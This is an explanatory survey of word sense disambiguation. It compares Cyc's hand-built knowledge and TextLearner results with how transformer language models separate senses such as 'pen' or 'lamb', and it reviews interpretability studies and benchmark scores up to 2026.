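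Cyc's staff wrote the facts behind these associations by hand, but TextLearner uses them much as a statistical method uses word counts, and it can make the same kind of error. In "Their albums broke many sales records", "albums" is close to the music-recording sense of "records", so the program favors that sense even though it is the wrong one here.

TextLearner can correct this mistake with its other main source of evidence, which is whether a sense contributes to an interpretation of a larger phrase. "Sales records" has a sensible interpretation if records are best performances, so that sense gains support. In the phrase "worn book", "book" could mean a written work, as in "I've read all her books", or a physical copy. "Worn" is also ambiguous, since it can describe clothes that someone has on or a person who looks tired. Cycorp's parsers produce only one interpretation of the whole phrase,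 a copy with wear and tear. TextLearner rewards the senses that this interpretation uses and penalizes the others.

The same idea works for whole sentences when part of the meaning is already in the knowledge base. The first sentence of the Wikipedia article on Angola described it as a country in southwestern Africa and listed its neighbors. Cyc's lexicon links "Angola" to the country and to a prison in Louisiana. The parsers turned the sentence into many long, competing formulas, and Cyc searched them for parts that it could prove. It could prove that Angola is a country, which counted heavily in favor of that sense.

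But a sense gains this support only when Cyc can already prove something the sentence states. Sentences full of new information therefore benefit least, although they are the most useful ones for a program to learn from.

Metaphor causes a different problem. An idea or a saying can be called worn, but both would fail the test for "worn book" because neither undergoes physical wear. TextLearner's developers wrote that their criteria might help to detect a metaphor but could not interpret one. The exception is a metaphor so common that the staff have entered it in the lexicon as another sense of the word.

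### The box and the pen

Lenat wrote that knowing a few things about boxes and pens settles what "pen" means in the two sentences, but he did not list those things or show Cyc using them. Published examples of Cyc's reasoning are scarce, and Davis (2016) complained in *Evaluating CYC* that most of them merely combine links between collections with argument constraints. The following solution is therefore a reconstruction in the style of Cyc's rules, not a record of what Cyc did.

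Suppose, as Bar-Hillel did, that "pen" means either a writing pen or a playpen. Four rules are enough:

1. inside(x, y) → smaller(x, y)
2. smaller(x, y) → not smaller(y, x)
3. WritingPen(x) and Box(y) → smaller(x, y)
4. Box(x) and Playpen(y) → smaller(x, y)

Rule 1 means that a thing is smaller than whatever it is inside. Rule 2 means that two things cannot each be smaller than the other. Rules 3 and 4 give the usual sizes of pens, boxes and playpens. Rule 2 always holds, and the others would be true by default.

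Now take "The box is in the pen" and assume that the pen is a writing pen. By rule 1, the box is smaller than the pen. By rule 3, the pen is smaller than the box. Rule 2 does not allow both, so this reading conflicts with what Cyc would expect. If the pen is a playpen, rules 1 and 4 both make the box smaller than the pen, and nothing conflicts. The same rules give the opposite answer for "The pen is in the box":

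| Reading | What "inside" requires | Usual sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box in a writing pen | Box smaller than pen | Pen smaller than box | Conflict |
| Box in a playpen | Box smaller than playpen | Box smaller than playpen | Fits |
| Writing pen in a box | Pen smaller than box | Pen smaller than box | Fits |
| Playpen in a box | Playpen smaller than box | Box smaller than playpen | Conflict |

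The rules about size can distinguish the two sorts of pen because they take into account which object is inside the other. Simple argument constraints could not, because a relation for containment has to accept many kinds of physical objects, and both sorts of pen are physical objects. Closeness would not help either, for the same reason that word counts do not.

The rules must be defaults because they can be wrong. Shops sell playpens folded in cartons, so a parent who has just received a delivery may say "The pen is in the box" and mean the playpen. Cyc's staff could handle Bar-Hillel's fairy tale by creating a microtheory with its own sizes. For the carton, they would need a more specific rule, such as that a folded object takes up less space, and Cyc would also have to infer from the conversation that the playpen was folded.

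Rule 1 also depends on the sense of "in". It should apply only when one object completely encloses the other, since a man in a hat is larger than the hat. Cyc distinguishes several senses of "in", and a recorded talk about its later parser, *Semantic Construction Grammar* (2012), has slides on them. Cyc would therefore have to choose senses for "in" and "pen" together, which multiplies the readings it must check.

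As with occupations, the staff would need only one general size rule and a typical size for each kind of object, rather than a rule for every pair of objects. The engine would still have to find the relevant sizes among millions of other assertions.

### Measured accuracy

In 2006 Cycorp tested TextLearner on four Wikipedia articles, about Angola, backgammon, biology and Thomas Jefferson, with a total of 13,535 words. Cycorp chose unrelated subjects so that unusually good or bad coverage of one subject would not distort the result. A person decided which concept was correct for each ambiguous word.

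Cyc's candidates included the correct concept for 71.52% of the 2,096 ambiguous words. In those cases, Cyc had three candidates on average. A random choice would have been right 33.49% of the time, and TextLearner was right 56.61% of the time. Cycorp described this as 69% better than chance, a relative improvement that corresponds to 23 percentage points.

Those accuracy figures leave out the words for which Cyc lacked the correct concept. TextLearner could still prefer one of the candidates for such a word, and it was bound to be wrong. To find how often it was right on all the ambiguous words, one has to multiply the two rates:

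0.7152 × 0.5661 ≈ 0.405

TextLearner thus chose the correct concept for about 40% of the ambiguous words, compared with about 24% expected from random choice. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each article.

| Article | Ambiguous words | Correct concept available | Chosen when available | Random choice when available | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | 277 | 82.67% | 53.64% | 33.83% | 44% |
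| Backgammon | 767 | 61.80% | 53.80% | 30.43% | 33% |
| Biology | 380 | 79.21% | 68.85% | 38.20% | 55% |
| Thomas Jefferson | 672 | 73.66% | 53.23% | 33.40% | 39% |
| All four | 2,096 | 71.52% | 56.61% | 33.49% | 40% |

The Backgammon article had the worst coverage, with the right concept missing for 38% of the ambiguous words. TextLearner could not have scored more than 62% on it, even if it had chosen correctly whenever the right concept was available. Across all four articles, missing concepts caused 597 errors and wrong choices caused about 650.

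Chance is also a low standard, because many words have one sense that is far more common than the others, and always choosing it usually does much better than guessing. Cycorp did not report how well that method would have done on these articles. However, TextLearner had no sentences with labeled senses to learn from, and its developers had not yet tuned the weights it gave to different kinds of evidence. They planned to run the program repeatedly on the same documents so that it could learn which changes improved its choices.

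Schneider and Witbrock had no comparable figures for the later parser, which they said they had not yet evaluated rigorously. They explained that this was difficult because one sentence can have several equally good translations into logic, so a test that accepts only one would mark correct translations as wrong. Measuring how much text the parser can translate is easier but misleading, because a few patterns that match too readily raise the figure while making the translations worse. They planned to have people check its interpretations of photograph captions. A year after they presented the paper, Davis was still asking Cycorp for a public demonstration that Cyc could rule out impossible readings of text, a task he thought it should excel at.

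### When the right sense is missing

At Stanford University, Cox was working on a program that judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task called textual entailment. He wanted to know whether ResearchCyc could supply the common sense the program lacked. He took 20 pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first but the program had wrongly judged that it did not, and checked by hand what relevant knowledge ResearchCyc 1.0 contained for each.

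One pair required the inference that "Atlanta Brave pitcher Tom Glavine" plays for the Atlanta Braves. ResearchCyc contained no baseball teams and linked "pitcher" to only one meaning, a vessel for serving drinks, so Cyc would not have treated the word as ambiguous. Checking whether a jug can speak could have ruled out that meaning, but Cyc would have had no other meaning to use.

In another pair, the first sentence stated that a bullet fired by John Hinckley wounded Ronald Reagan, and the second stated that Hinckley shot him. The only full translation of "shoot", a template like the one for "eat", meant recording images, as in shooting a film. ResearchCyc also linked "shoot" to firing a weapon, but the link did not specify who fires or what gets hit. Cox found no clear connection between firing a weapon and suffering an injury.

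Other common verbs had similar gaps. "Ignore" had no entry. "Hold" could mean keeping someone captive or holding an object, but not holding a concert. The only relevant sense of "appoint" covered one state appointing an ambassador to another, which did not fit a president appointing the head of the CIA.

A program using Cyc's lexicon could miss the right sense of a word even when the lexicon contained it. Cox made up the sentences "John bought a car from Paul" and "Paul sold a car to John". ResearchCyc translated the first as a buying event. For "sell" followed by "to", it had only a translation that meant offering something for sale. The lexicon listed the correct translation under a different grammatical pattern, so a program that looked up the pattern in the sentence would have missed it.

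Cox concluded that gaps in the lexicon hurt most, and that "even too many ambiguous translations would be better than none". Surplus senses at least give the other methods something to work on. He found ResearchCyc more useful for comparing individual words. It connected "hippo" with "hippopotamus", and its ontology linked medical treatment to helping someone, which could have shown that a hospital that treats injured surfers assists them.

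Cox's 20 cases cannot show how often ResearchCyc fails. He picked sentences that Stanford's program had already failed on, so they were probably harder than average. He also used Stanford's tools to analyze the grammar, because he could not get Cyc's own language software to work in the early releases. His study does show what kinds of concepts can be missing, as about a quarter were in TextLearner's test. The gaps included ordinary senses of everyday words.

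### Narrower subjects and learned choices

Cyc did better when Cycorp could restrict the subject. *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that let researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, ask questions about its patient records in English. Extending Cyc by about 2% gave it nearly complete coverage of the terms used in heart surgery, but it had a concept for only about 24% of the Wikipedia pages that people visited most in a typical hour.

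When a doctor typed a question, the system looked up every term it recognized and removed unlikely senses with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a program had learned from examples. The tests used general categories in Cyc's ontology, such as whether a concept was a medical event or a body part. A test on a category applies to thousands of words, so 29 example questions were enough for the initial training.

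The system then turned the question into fragments such as "the patient ID is" followed by a blank. The doctor selected the fragments that matched the question, and Cyc worked out how to combine them. It distinguished a valve from the operation to implant it because one is an object and the other an event. A patient is human, and so could be the person receiving the operation. Often only one way of combining the fragments remained.

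This product was useful, but it was a weak test of how well Cyc chooses between senses. Lenat and colleagues note that medical questions contain few words with several meanings, and most of the ambiguity they describe concerns how the parts of a question relate. In "Patients with x less than 30 days after y in 2009", for example, it is unclear which event happened in 2009. The system drew timelines to show the doctor the difference, and relied on the doctor to confirm the final interpretation.

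In *Analogical Word Sense Disambiguation*, Barbella and Forbus (2013) of Northwestern University used the Cyc concepts in ResearchCyc's lexicon as word senses, but had a program learn how to choose among them. For every word in a training sentence, the program stored the correct sense along with the other words, their concepts and the grammar. When the word appeared again, the program found the most similar stored case, or a generalization from several cases, and copied its sense.

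In one experiment, the program had to decide whether "star" meant a famous person or an object in the sky. It chose correctly in about 80% of 104 Wikipedia sentences, where guessing would give 50%. With only two training examples, it reached 73%.

The other experiment was closer to ordinary reading. The program worked through a chapter of a popular science book, and Barbella and Forbus gave it the correct answers after each section of about ten sentences. It was right on 70.2% of the 131 choices where it had already seen the word with more than one interpretation. In 79 of these, the interpretations shared the same word sense and differed only in how the word related to the rest of the sentence, a distinction that most tests of word senses ignore. Accuracy over all 528 choices was lower, at 41.1%, mainly because many words or senses had not appeared in earlier sections.

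Barbella and Forbus had simplified the sentences so that their parser could handle them. Their program also made some mistakes because it relied on similarity. For the first "depth" in "The depth of the can differs from the depth of the other can", it retrieved "Depth differs from volume". The sentences look alike, but the one about the cans refers to the depth of a particular can, while the retrieved one refers to depth in general.

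## How a language model settles the sense of a word

Engineers train a language model to predict words, and it learns to tell a word's senses apart as far as this improves its predictions. It has no list of senses and no separate step for choosing one. Cyc, by contrast, has a lexicon that lists possible meanings for "pen", and its parsers test them one by one.

### Learning by prediction

During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of existing text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program looks up the word that did come next and computes a penalty:

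penalty = −log₂(probability the model gave to the actual word)

The penalty is zero if the model gives the correct word a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The program then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from a variation in which the program hides words in the middle of a passage and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. Neither kind of model receives labels showing which sense a word has.

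Suppose a text reads "The farmer drove the pigs into the pen and closed the", and the next word is "gate". To use invented numbers, "gate" comes next 42% of the time if "pen" means an enclosure and never if it means a writing tool, and the writing-tool sense is 20 times as common in text. A model that could not tell the two senses apart would average over them, giving the enclosure a weight of only 1/21. It would then give "gate" a probability of 2%, for a penalty of 5.6 bits. A model that recognized the enclosure sense would give "gate" a probability of 42%, for a penalty of 1.3 bits.

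Training therefore favors any adjustment that helps the model recognize the enclosure. This one sentence does not require that, since a model might learn to predict "gate" directly from "pigs" and "closed". But recognizing the enclosure also helps the model predict whatever the writer mentions next, such as mud, fences or feeding time. A network that works out the sense once can use it in all these predictions.

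### From fixed vectors to contextual vectors

Neural networks work with numbers, so a language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Older programs such as word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, gave each word one vector, the same in every sentence, and words with similar neighbors got similar vectors. The vector for "pen" therefore mixed its uses for a writing tool and for an enclosure, and the more common sense dominated.

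BERT and today's chatbots use a design called the transformer. A transformer starts with one fixed vector per word, then revises it in a series of layers, using information from the other words in the text. The result is a contextual vector, specific to that occurrence of the word.

The revision depends on an operation called attention. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied it with pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", in which one word changes the meaning of "lamb" from food to animal. To update the vector for "lamb", the network goes through these steps:

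1. It computes three new vectors for each word, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the word's current vector by tables of learned numbers.
2. It compares the query of "lamb" with the key of every word, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It divides the total by the square root of the key's length to get a score.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of a word with score s is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all the words.
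4. It multiplies each word's value by its weight, adds up the results, and adds the total to the vector for "lamb".

The query thus determines which words matter to "lamb", and the values determine what they contribute. With invented scores, the weights might be:

| Word | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0.015 |
| liked | 1 | 0.041 |
| the | 0 | 0.015 |
| marinated | 4 | 0.818 |
| lamb | 2 | 0.111 |

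Suppose a vector has only two numbers, one for how animal-like a thing is and one for how food-like. "Lamb" starts at (1, 1), which mixes the two senses. If the value of "marinated" is (−1, 1) and the other values are zero, the update adds 0.82 × (−1, 1) and the vector becomes (0.18, 1.82), clearly the food sense. If the word is "friendly" instead, with a value of (1, −1), the same arithmetic gives (1.82, 0.18), the animal sense. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.

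Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out these steps in parallel, each using its own learned numbers. Another component then processes each word's vector separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the revised vectors. In the smallest model that Rivière and Trott examined, one head gave the clue word an average weight of 0.76, close to the weight of "marinated" in the invented example.

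A model needs word order to tell "the box is in the pen" from "the pen is in the box", because the two sentences contain the same words. Transformers receive information about each word's position, so they can distinguish "in the pen" from "pen is in". One layer might register that "pen" follows "in the", and a later layer might combine this with "box" to represent the pen as the container.

Chatbots process text from left to right, so a word's vector can draw only on that word and the ones before it. In "The box is in the pen", "pen" comes last, so its vector can reflect the whole sentence. In "The pen is in the box", only "The" comes before "pen", so the vector for "pen" cannot reflect the box. The vectors for later words can still draw on "pen", which is enough to predict what follows. BERT's vectors draw on the words on both sides.

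### The pen in probabilities

Bar-Hillel thought that no program could work out that the box was in a playpen. Probability theory shows what a program that learns from text would need in order to do so. By Bayes' rule, the final odds between two senses are the starting odds multiplied by how much the context favors one of them:

odds of enclosure = (starting odds of enclosure) × (probability of the context given enclosure ÷ probability of the context given writing tool)

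Suppose again, with invented numbers, that writers mean the writing tool 20 times as often as the enclosure, and that the words "The box is in the" are 40 times as likely before "pen" when it means the enclosure. The odds are then 1/20 × 40, or 2 to 1 for the enclosure. The context has to favor the enclosure by more than 20 to 1 to make it the more likely sense.

| Sentence | What the context favors | Final odds |
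|---|---|---|
| The box is in the pen | Enclosure, 40 to 1 | 2 to 1 for the enclosure |
| The box is in the pen, with weaker learning | Enclosure, 10 to 1 | 2 to 1 for the writing tool |
| The pen is in the box | Writing tool, 5 to 1 | 100 to 1 for the writing tool |

A language model does not do this calculation as a separate step, and it need not pick a single sense. If the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of an enclosure, good predictions would give two-thirds of the probability to continuations that suit that sense. The calculation shows how strong the evidence must be, however the network obtains it.

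For the figure of 40 to be right, the model must have learned that "in" makes the pen the container and the box its contents, and that people put boxes in playpens but not in writing pens. The second could be knowledge of sizes, as Bar-Hillel supposed, or a pattern in what people describe as being inside each kind of pen, such as toys and blankets in playpens and ink in writing pens. A later section discusses how far text can supply such facts when nobody states them.

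The rest of Bar-Hillel's story makes the problem easier than he thought. Little John is looking for his toy box, and writers mention children and toys much more often near playpens than near writing pens. If these words favor the playpen by 30 to 1, they turn odds of 20 to 1 against it into 1.5 to 1 for it, without any knowledge of what fits inside what. But the same words would also favor the playpen in "The pen was in the toy box", so a tester has to swap the pen and the box to find out whether a model uses more than the topic.

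### Evidence that senses separate inside models

In early studies of BERT and similar models, researchers read out the models' vectors and found that different senses of a word produce different vectors. Ethayarajh showed in 2019 that a word's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence in the higher layers. Ait Hou and Hwa, in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), credit Ethayarajh and Wiedemann and colleagues, who also published in 2019, with showing that vectors group by word before they group by sense. In 2021 Loureiro and colleagues found that BERT could come close to human accuracy on the broad senses of selected nouns, given ample labeled examples.

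Rivière and Trott compared the vectors with people's ratings of how closely related a word's meanings were in pairs of sentences like those about the lamb. For each pair, they measured the angle between the word's two vectors, then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings these angles explained. They used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The angles explained 15% of the variation in the smallest model and about 60% in one 500 times its size. The comparable figure for agreement between people was 64%.

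In the saved copies, scores jumped after 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and the smallest model had nearly reached its final score 1.4% of the way through training. Some heads in that model began to give more weight to the clue word at about the same time.

To find out whether these heads mattered, Rivière and Trott disabled them by setting their query and key tables to zero. In the smallest model, this lowered the score more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, by about a fifth of the original score. In a model about 30 times larger, disabling the six most promising heads had a very small effect, and no effect in the layer with the best vectors. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and several of them probably do overlapping work.

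Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, looked for the layers in which larger models settle a word's sense. They gave three models, the largest being the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, pairs of sentences that used a word such as "bank" in different senses. The distance between the word's two vectors was greatest in the middle layers and then shrank. In Qwen, the typical distance (0 means that the vectors point the same way) was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. The model's predictions for the two sentences still kept moving apart until the end. Looking for senses only in the last layers can therefore underestimate their separation, a caution that *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) applies to its own method.

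Scott and colleagues also took the vector for the ambiguous word from one sentence, put it into the same layer while the model processed the other sentence, and compared the model's ten most likely next words with those for the first sentence. In Qwen, about 24% of them matched when the swap was in the early layers, about two-thirds in the middle layers and 95% in the late layers. The late result is unsurprising, since a model computes its prediction from the final vector, but the middle result suggests that the vector already carried much of the difference between the sentences by then.

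Some of the test sentences have a problem. In the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the clue comes after "pen". The models read from left to right, so the vector for "pen" should have been the same in both sentences. It is unclear how this pair passed a check that required different predictions. The study is better evidence that the layers do different work than of exactly where a model settles a sense.

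*Perturbation* (2026) describes a way to detect word senses without comparing vectors. The method slightly changes what a model has learned, training it to expect a made-up word, "glam", in place of a word such as "apple" in one sentence, and then traces how the change affects other sentences. If the model treats the fruit and the company differently, a change made in a sentence about eating an apple should affect other sentences about fruit more than sentences about the company. The researchers tested 20 ambiguous words with 100 sentences each and found separate senses. In three of the five models, the method separated the senses more clearly than the vectors from the best layer did.

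### Topic, frequency and the form of the word

The vectors for a word might differ for reasons other than its sense. Sentences about a river bank mention water and mud, while sentences about a financial bank mention money, so the vectors for "bank" would differ even if the network had recorded only the topic. Scott and colleagues tested another possible cause, word order, by comparing "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, changing the order moved the vector for a word by 0.22, compared with 0.55 for a change of sense. Word order therefore affects the vector but does not explain most of the difference. This test does not rule out topic as a cause, because the reordered sentences are about the same things. A stricter control would compare the same sense of a word in sentences on different subjects.

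Rivière and Trott's sentences differ in only one word, so much of the context stays the same. But that word still suggests a topic, as "marinated" suggests cooking. For most ambiguous words, topic and sense go together, which is partly why word counts worked as well as they did. Sentences like Bar-Hillel's, which keep the topic fixed and change the word order, would settle whether a model relies on more than topic, but these experiments were not built around them.

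Much of what looks like meaning may also be only the form of the word. Ait Hou and Hwa compared which neurons, the individual units of a network, were active for pairs of words in context. Two uses of the same word with different meanings, such as "bank" (money) and "bank" (river), shared more activity than two different words with the same meaning. This held in nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion adjustable numbers. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the excess due to word form fell from 74% of the possible range in the first layer to 29% in the last, so later layers reflected meaning more, but word form still had an effect.

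How common a word is seems to matter less here. Its correlation with the size of the word-form effect was only 0.15, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation.

Ait Hou and Hwa also found neurons that did respond to sense, though they made up less than 1% of the total. They disabled these neurons in GPT-2 by fixing their activity at its average value, then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Disabling the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other. Disabling the neurons for the other sense had a weaker but still selective effect, raising perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with their own sense and lowering it by 0.10 on the rest. Disabling the same number of neurons that did not respond to sense changed little. A few neurons therefore help GPT-2 predict text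 containing one sense of a word but not the other. However, a neuron that responded to finance in general could pass the same test, so these neurons may respond to topic rather than word sense.

A model may produce different vectors for different uses of a word and still not divide those uses into the senses a dictionary lists. In *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch report that sorting a word's uses into senses without labeled examples is still an unsolved problem.

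### Whether anyone can read off a rule

Cyc would choose the playpen because of a few rules about size that anyone can inspect. A vector that separates the two senses shows which one the network favors, but not why. Interpretability research, which tries to make the inside of a network readable, partly answers this objection.

Researchers often study a model's activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite that activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Ideally each feature stands for one idea. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this in GPT-2 in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They used 1,112 pairs of contexts, such as astronauts walking in outer "space" and the "space" between someone's teeth, and checked whether the strongest feature changed when the meaning did.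 It changed more reliably in deeper layers, and most reliably in the output of attention, as expected if attention carries the clues from surrounding words.

However, Ait Hou and Hwa found that between 18% and 36% of the active features in two small models blended the senses of a word. One feature responded to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "win", although its automatically generated label described adjectives and adverbs of intensity.

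*Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) presents ACROS, a method that adds a separate set of sense variables to an ordinary trained model. Users can adjust these variables to steer the model toward a different word, with little effect on its other predictions. The variables make the model's choice visible but do not explain it. When used to pick a word's sense, they do only about as well as always taking the first sense listed in WordNet.

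Attention heads come closer to a rule that we can put into words. The head with the average weight of 0.76 seemed to follow the rule "look at the adjective before the noun". Rivière and Trott tested this by adding a few empty words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head then gave most of its weight to "of", so its rule was closer to "look at the previous word". Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". But even that head's rule is about where to look, whereas Cyc's rules describe the things that words refer to. None of this work has extracted from a network anything like the statement that a box is larger than a writing pen.

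### Where the method breaks

Language models' most obvious weakness is with rare senses. If a word has its common sense 1,000 times as often as a rare one, the context must favor the rare sense by more than 1,000 to 1 for the rare sense to be more likely. The model has also seen few examples of the rare sense, so it has had less chance to learn which contexts favor it. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026), in *BALANCER*, give the example of a "final shot" held up by trouble with a rocket's ignition. "Shot" means a launch here, but a reader or program that missed the clue would take it to mean a gunshot. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, reports that models still often misclassify the less common senses, and that translation systems remain biased toward particular senses.

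BALANCER tries to correct the imbalance when a user asks a question, without retraining the model. It searches the web for example sentences and gives the model exactly two for each plausible sense of an English word, so rare senses get as much evidence as common ones. This improved results on test sets of rare and difficult senses. Earlier work by the same group found that giving a model more examples of one sense than another made it favor the common senses even more. The BALANCER study tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the errors found in the study do not show how often the newest models make such mistakes.

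There is less evidence about misleading contexts. A second paper by Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026), uses a sentence in which someone puts a "bat" back into a player's bag after a match. Their program ranks the nearby words by how similar they are to "bat", and "match", "player" and "bag" all point to the sports equipment. The same three words would mislead it in "After the match, a player found a bat asleep in the bag", where "asleep" should outweigh them. A method that multiplied the evidence from each word would be too confident, because all three reflect the same topic. A transformer can learn to avoid this, since it trains on whole sentences. In the paper's tests, small models trained to reason about neighboring words also did well on *Fool Me If You Can*, a set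 of sentences designed to trick such systems.

The wording of the question also affects the answer, although less than it used to. A study from 2025 found that accuracy varied by about five points depending on the prompt. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, compared a minimal prompt, with one sentence and a list of definitions, to a richer one that added the surrounding sentences, synonyms and further examples. The richer prompt scored 0.3 to 2.4 points higher in all eleven comparisons. In two open models they tested in more detail, the surrounding sentences helped most. Requiring the answer in a structured format lowered accuracy by about one point.

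Shuffling the list of senses, which normally starts with the most common one, lowered accuracy by 0.23 points on average across five models. Only Claude Opus 4.8 had a clear loss, of 0.76 points. The models chose the same sense both times in about 96% of cases, so they did not rely on the order of the list. They may still have favored common senses, since a model learns from its training text which senses are common.

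Leaving out the list of possible senses makes a larger difference. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) asked six older open models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Supplying the list raised average accuracy by about six points when the senses were broad. Without it, the models often drew finer distinctions than people do. For example, one model treated "club" as having different meanings for a sports club and a club that acts as an administrative body, although the human label for both was an organized group. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first helped with broad senses but slightly lowered accuracy with fine ones, perhaps because it led them to give more weight to small differences between the sentences.

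## Word sense tests from 2017 to 2026

Most published scores for word sense disambiguation come from one test or from corrected versions of it. Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli assembled it in *Word Sense Disambiguation* (2017) from five sets of texts used in research competitions between 2001 and 2015. A system reads ordinary text and chooses a WordNet sense for each labeled noun, verb, adjective and adverb. It scores a point when its choice matches the gold label, the answer the test counts as correct.

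The older test sets used different formats and versions of WordNet. Competing systems had often trained on different text, so a higher score did not always mean a better method. Raganato and colleagues converted all the labels to WordNet 3.0, checked the doubtful conversions by hand, and used the same software to identify parts of speech in every text. The combined test has 7,253 labeled words from 26 documents, including news stories, fiction and biomedical text. On average, each word has almost six possible senses.

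Some systems skip words they cannot handle, so researchers report an F-score, which combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of all the words that it gets right):

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system that answers 80 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F-score of about 67%. If a system answers every question, as language models normally do, its F-score equals its accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right.

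### Methods that use WordNet alone

The easiest method ignores the sentence and picks the sense that WordNet lists first. *Word Sense Disambiguation*, an NLP-progress web page that collects published results, lists a score of 65.2% for this method. WordNet's order comes from texts in which people labeled the senses, so the method amounts to choosing the most common sense, and it always interprets "pen" as a writing tool.

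In 1986 Michael Lesk proposed choosing the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the surrounding text. Suppose a dictionary defines one sense of "pen" as "a tool for writing with ink" and another as "an enclosure where small children play". In "The children play in the pen", the second definition shares "children" and "play" with the sentence, so Lesk's method chooses the enclosure. In "The box is in the pen", the method can't choose between them, because neither definition shares a word with the sentence. Raganato and colleagues tested a later version that also uses the definitions of related senses and gives more weight to rare words.

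A program called UKB uses the links between senses instead of the definitions. WordNet connects each sense to broader, narrower and otherwise related ones, which makes it a large network. Imagine a walker who starts at a word from the passage, such as "gate". At each step the walker usually follows a random link, but sometimes jumps back to one of the passage's words. UKB calculates the share of time the walker would spend at each sense:

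share(s) = c × (sum of share(n) ÷ links(n)) + (1 − c) × start(s)

The sum covers every sense n with a link to s, and links(n) is the number of links leaving n. The last term is the chance of arriving at s by a jump, and c, often 0.85, is the chance of following a link. UKB repeats the calculation until the shares settle. Senses close to many of the passage's words get larger shares, and UKB picks the sense of "pen" with the largest.

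UKB scored 67.3% when it also used data on how common each sense is, two points above the first-sense rule, and 57.5% without that data, almost eight points below the rule. On ordinary text, then, counts of past uses helped more than the network of relations that WordNet's editors built by hand. Lenat was right that frequency cannot separate the two sentences about the box and the pen, but it gives the right sense for most words in a newspaper.

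Neither Lesk's method nor UKB can separate those two sentences either, because both ignore the order of the words.

### Theorem proving over an ontology

In *Towards Word Sense Disambiguation by Reasoning* (2020), Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau tried a method closer to Cyc's. They took SUMO, the hand-built ontology that Taylor and colleagues had used to separate the senses of "meet", and translated it into first-order logic. They then used Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, to find out which senses were logically compatible.

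Their test consisted of 200 concrete nouns, not running text, and each noun came with a list of related words, such as "leg" for "turtle". WordNet has two senses of "turtle", the reptile and a sweater with a high collar, and nine of "leg", which makes 18 combinations. For each combination a program looked up the corresponding SUMO concepts and wrote a statement such as "some limb is part of some reptile". Vampire tried to prove the statement and then to disprove it. The program chose the sense of "turtle" with the largest surplus of proved statements over disproved ones.

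The experiment tested 46,568 statements and took more than 320 days of processor time, with Vampire allowed up to five minutes for each attempt. Vampire settled only 8.33% of the statements, and none of the 19,873 about events, such as turtles walking, because SUMO contained too little knowledge of events.

The method still chose the correct sense for 140 of the 200 nouns, or 70%. Random choice would have scored about 55%, and UKB scored 90%. Those figures include 48 nouns that have only one sense in WordNet. Assuming every method gets these right, theorem proving was correct for about 61% of the remaining nouns, random choice for 41% and UKB for 87%.

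The program wrongly took "donkey" to mean the symbol of the Democratic Party instead of the animal, possibly because SUMO has too few rules about hoofed mammals. In a list of vehicles, it correctly took "fighter" to mean the aircraft, while UKB chose a person who fights for a cause. In total it solved 14 nouns that UKB missed, so a program that always picked the better of the two answers would have reached 97%.

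This experiment shows how a sound method performs when the knowledge base lacks the relevant rules, as it usually did for Vampire. It does not show how Cyc would have performed, because Cyc relies on specialized reasoners instead of a general theorem prover.

### Trained systems and GPT-4o

Systems that learned from labeled examples did better than those that relied on WordNet alone. Their main source of examples was SemCor, 352 documents in which people had labeled about 226,000 words with WordNet senses. One of these systems, BEM (2020), uses one neural network to turn the ambiguous word, as it occurs in the sentence, into a vector, and another to turn each definition into a vector. It multiplies the word's vector with each definition's vector, number by number, adds up the products, and picks the definition with the largest total.

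BEM scored 79.0%. In 2021, ESCHER reached 80.7% and ConSeC reached 82.0%, or 83.2% with about three times as much labeled text. The best published scores stayed between 79% and 83% for years, and researchers assumed the design of the networks set the limit.

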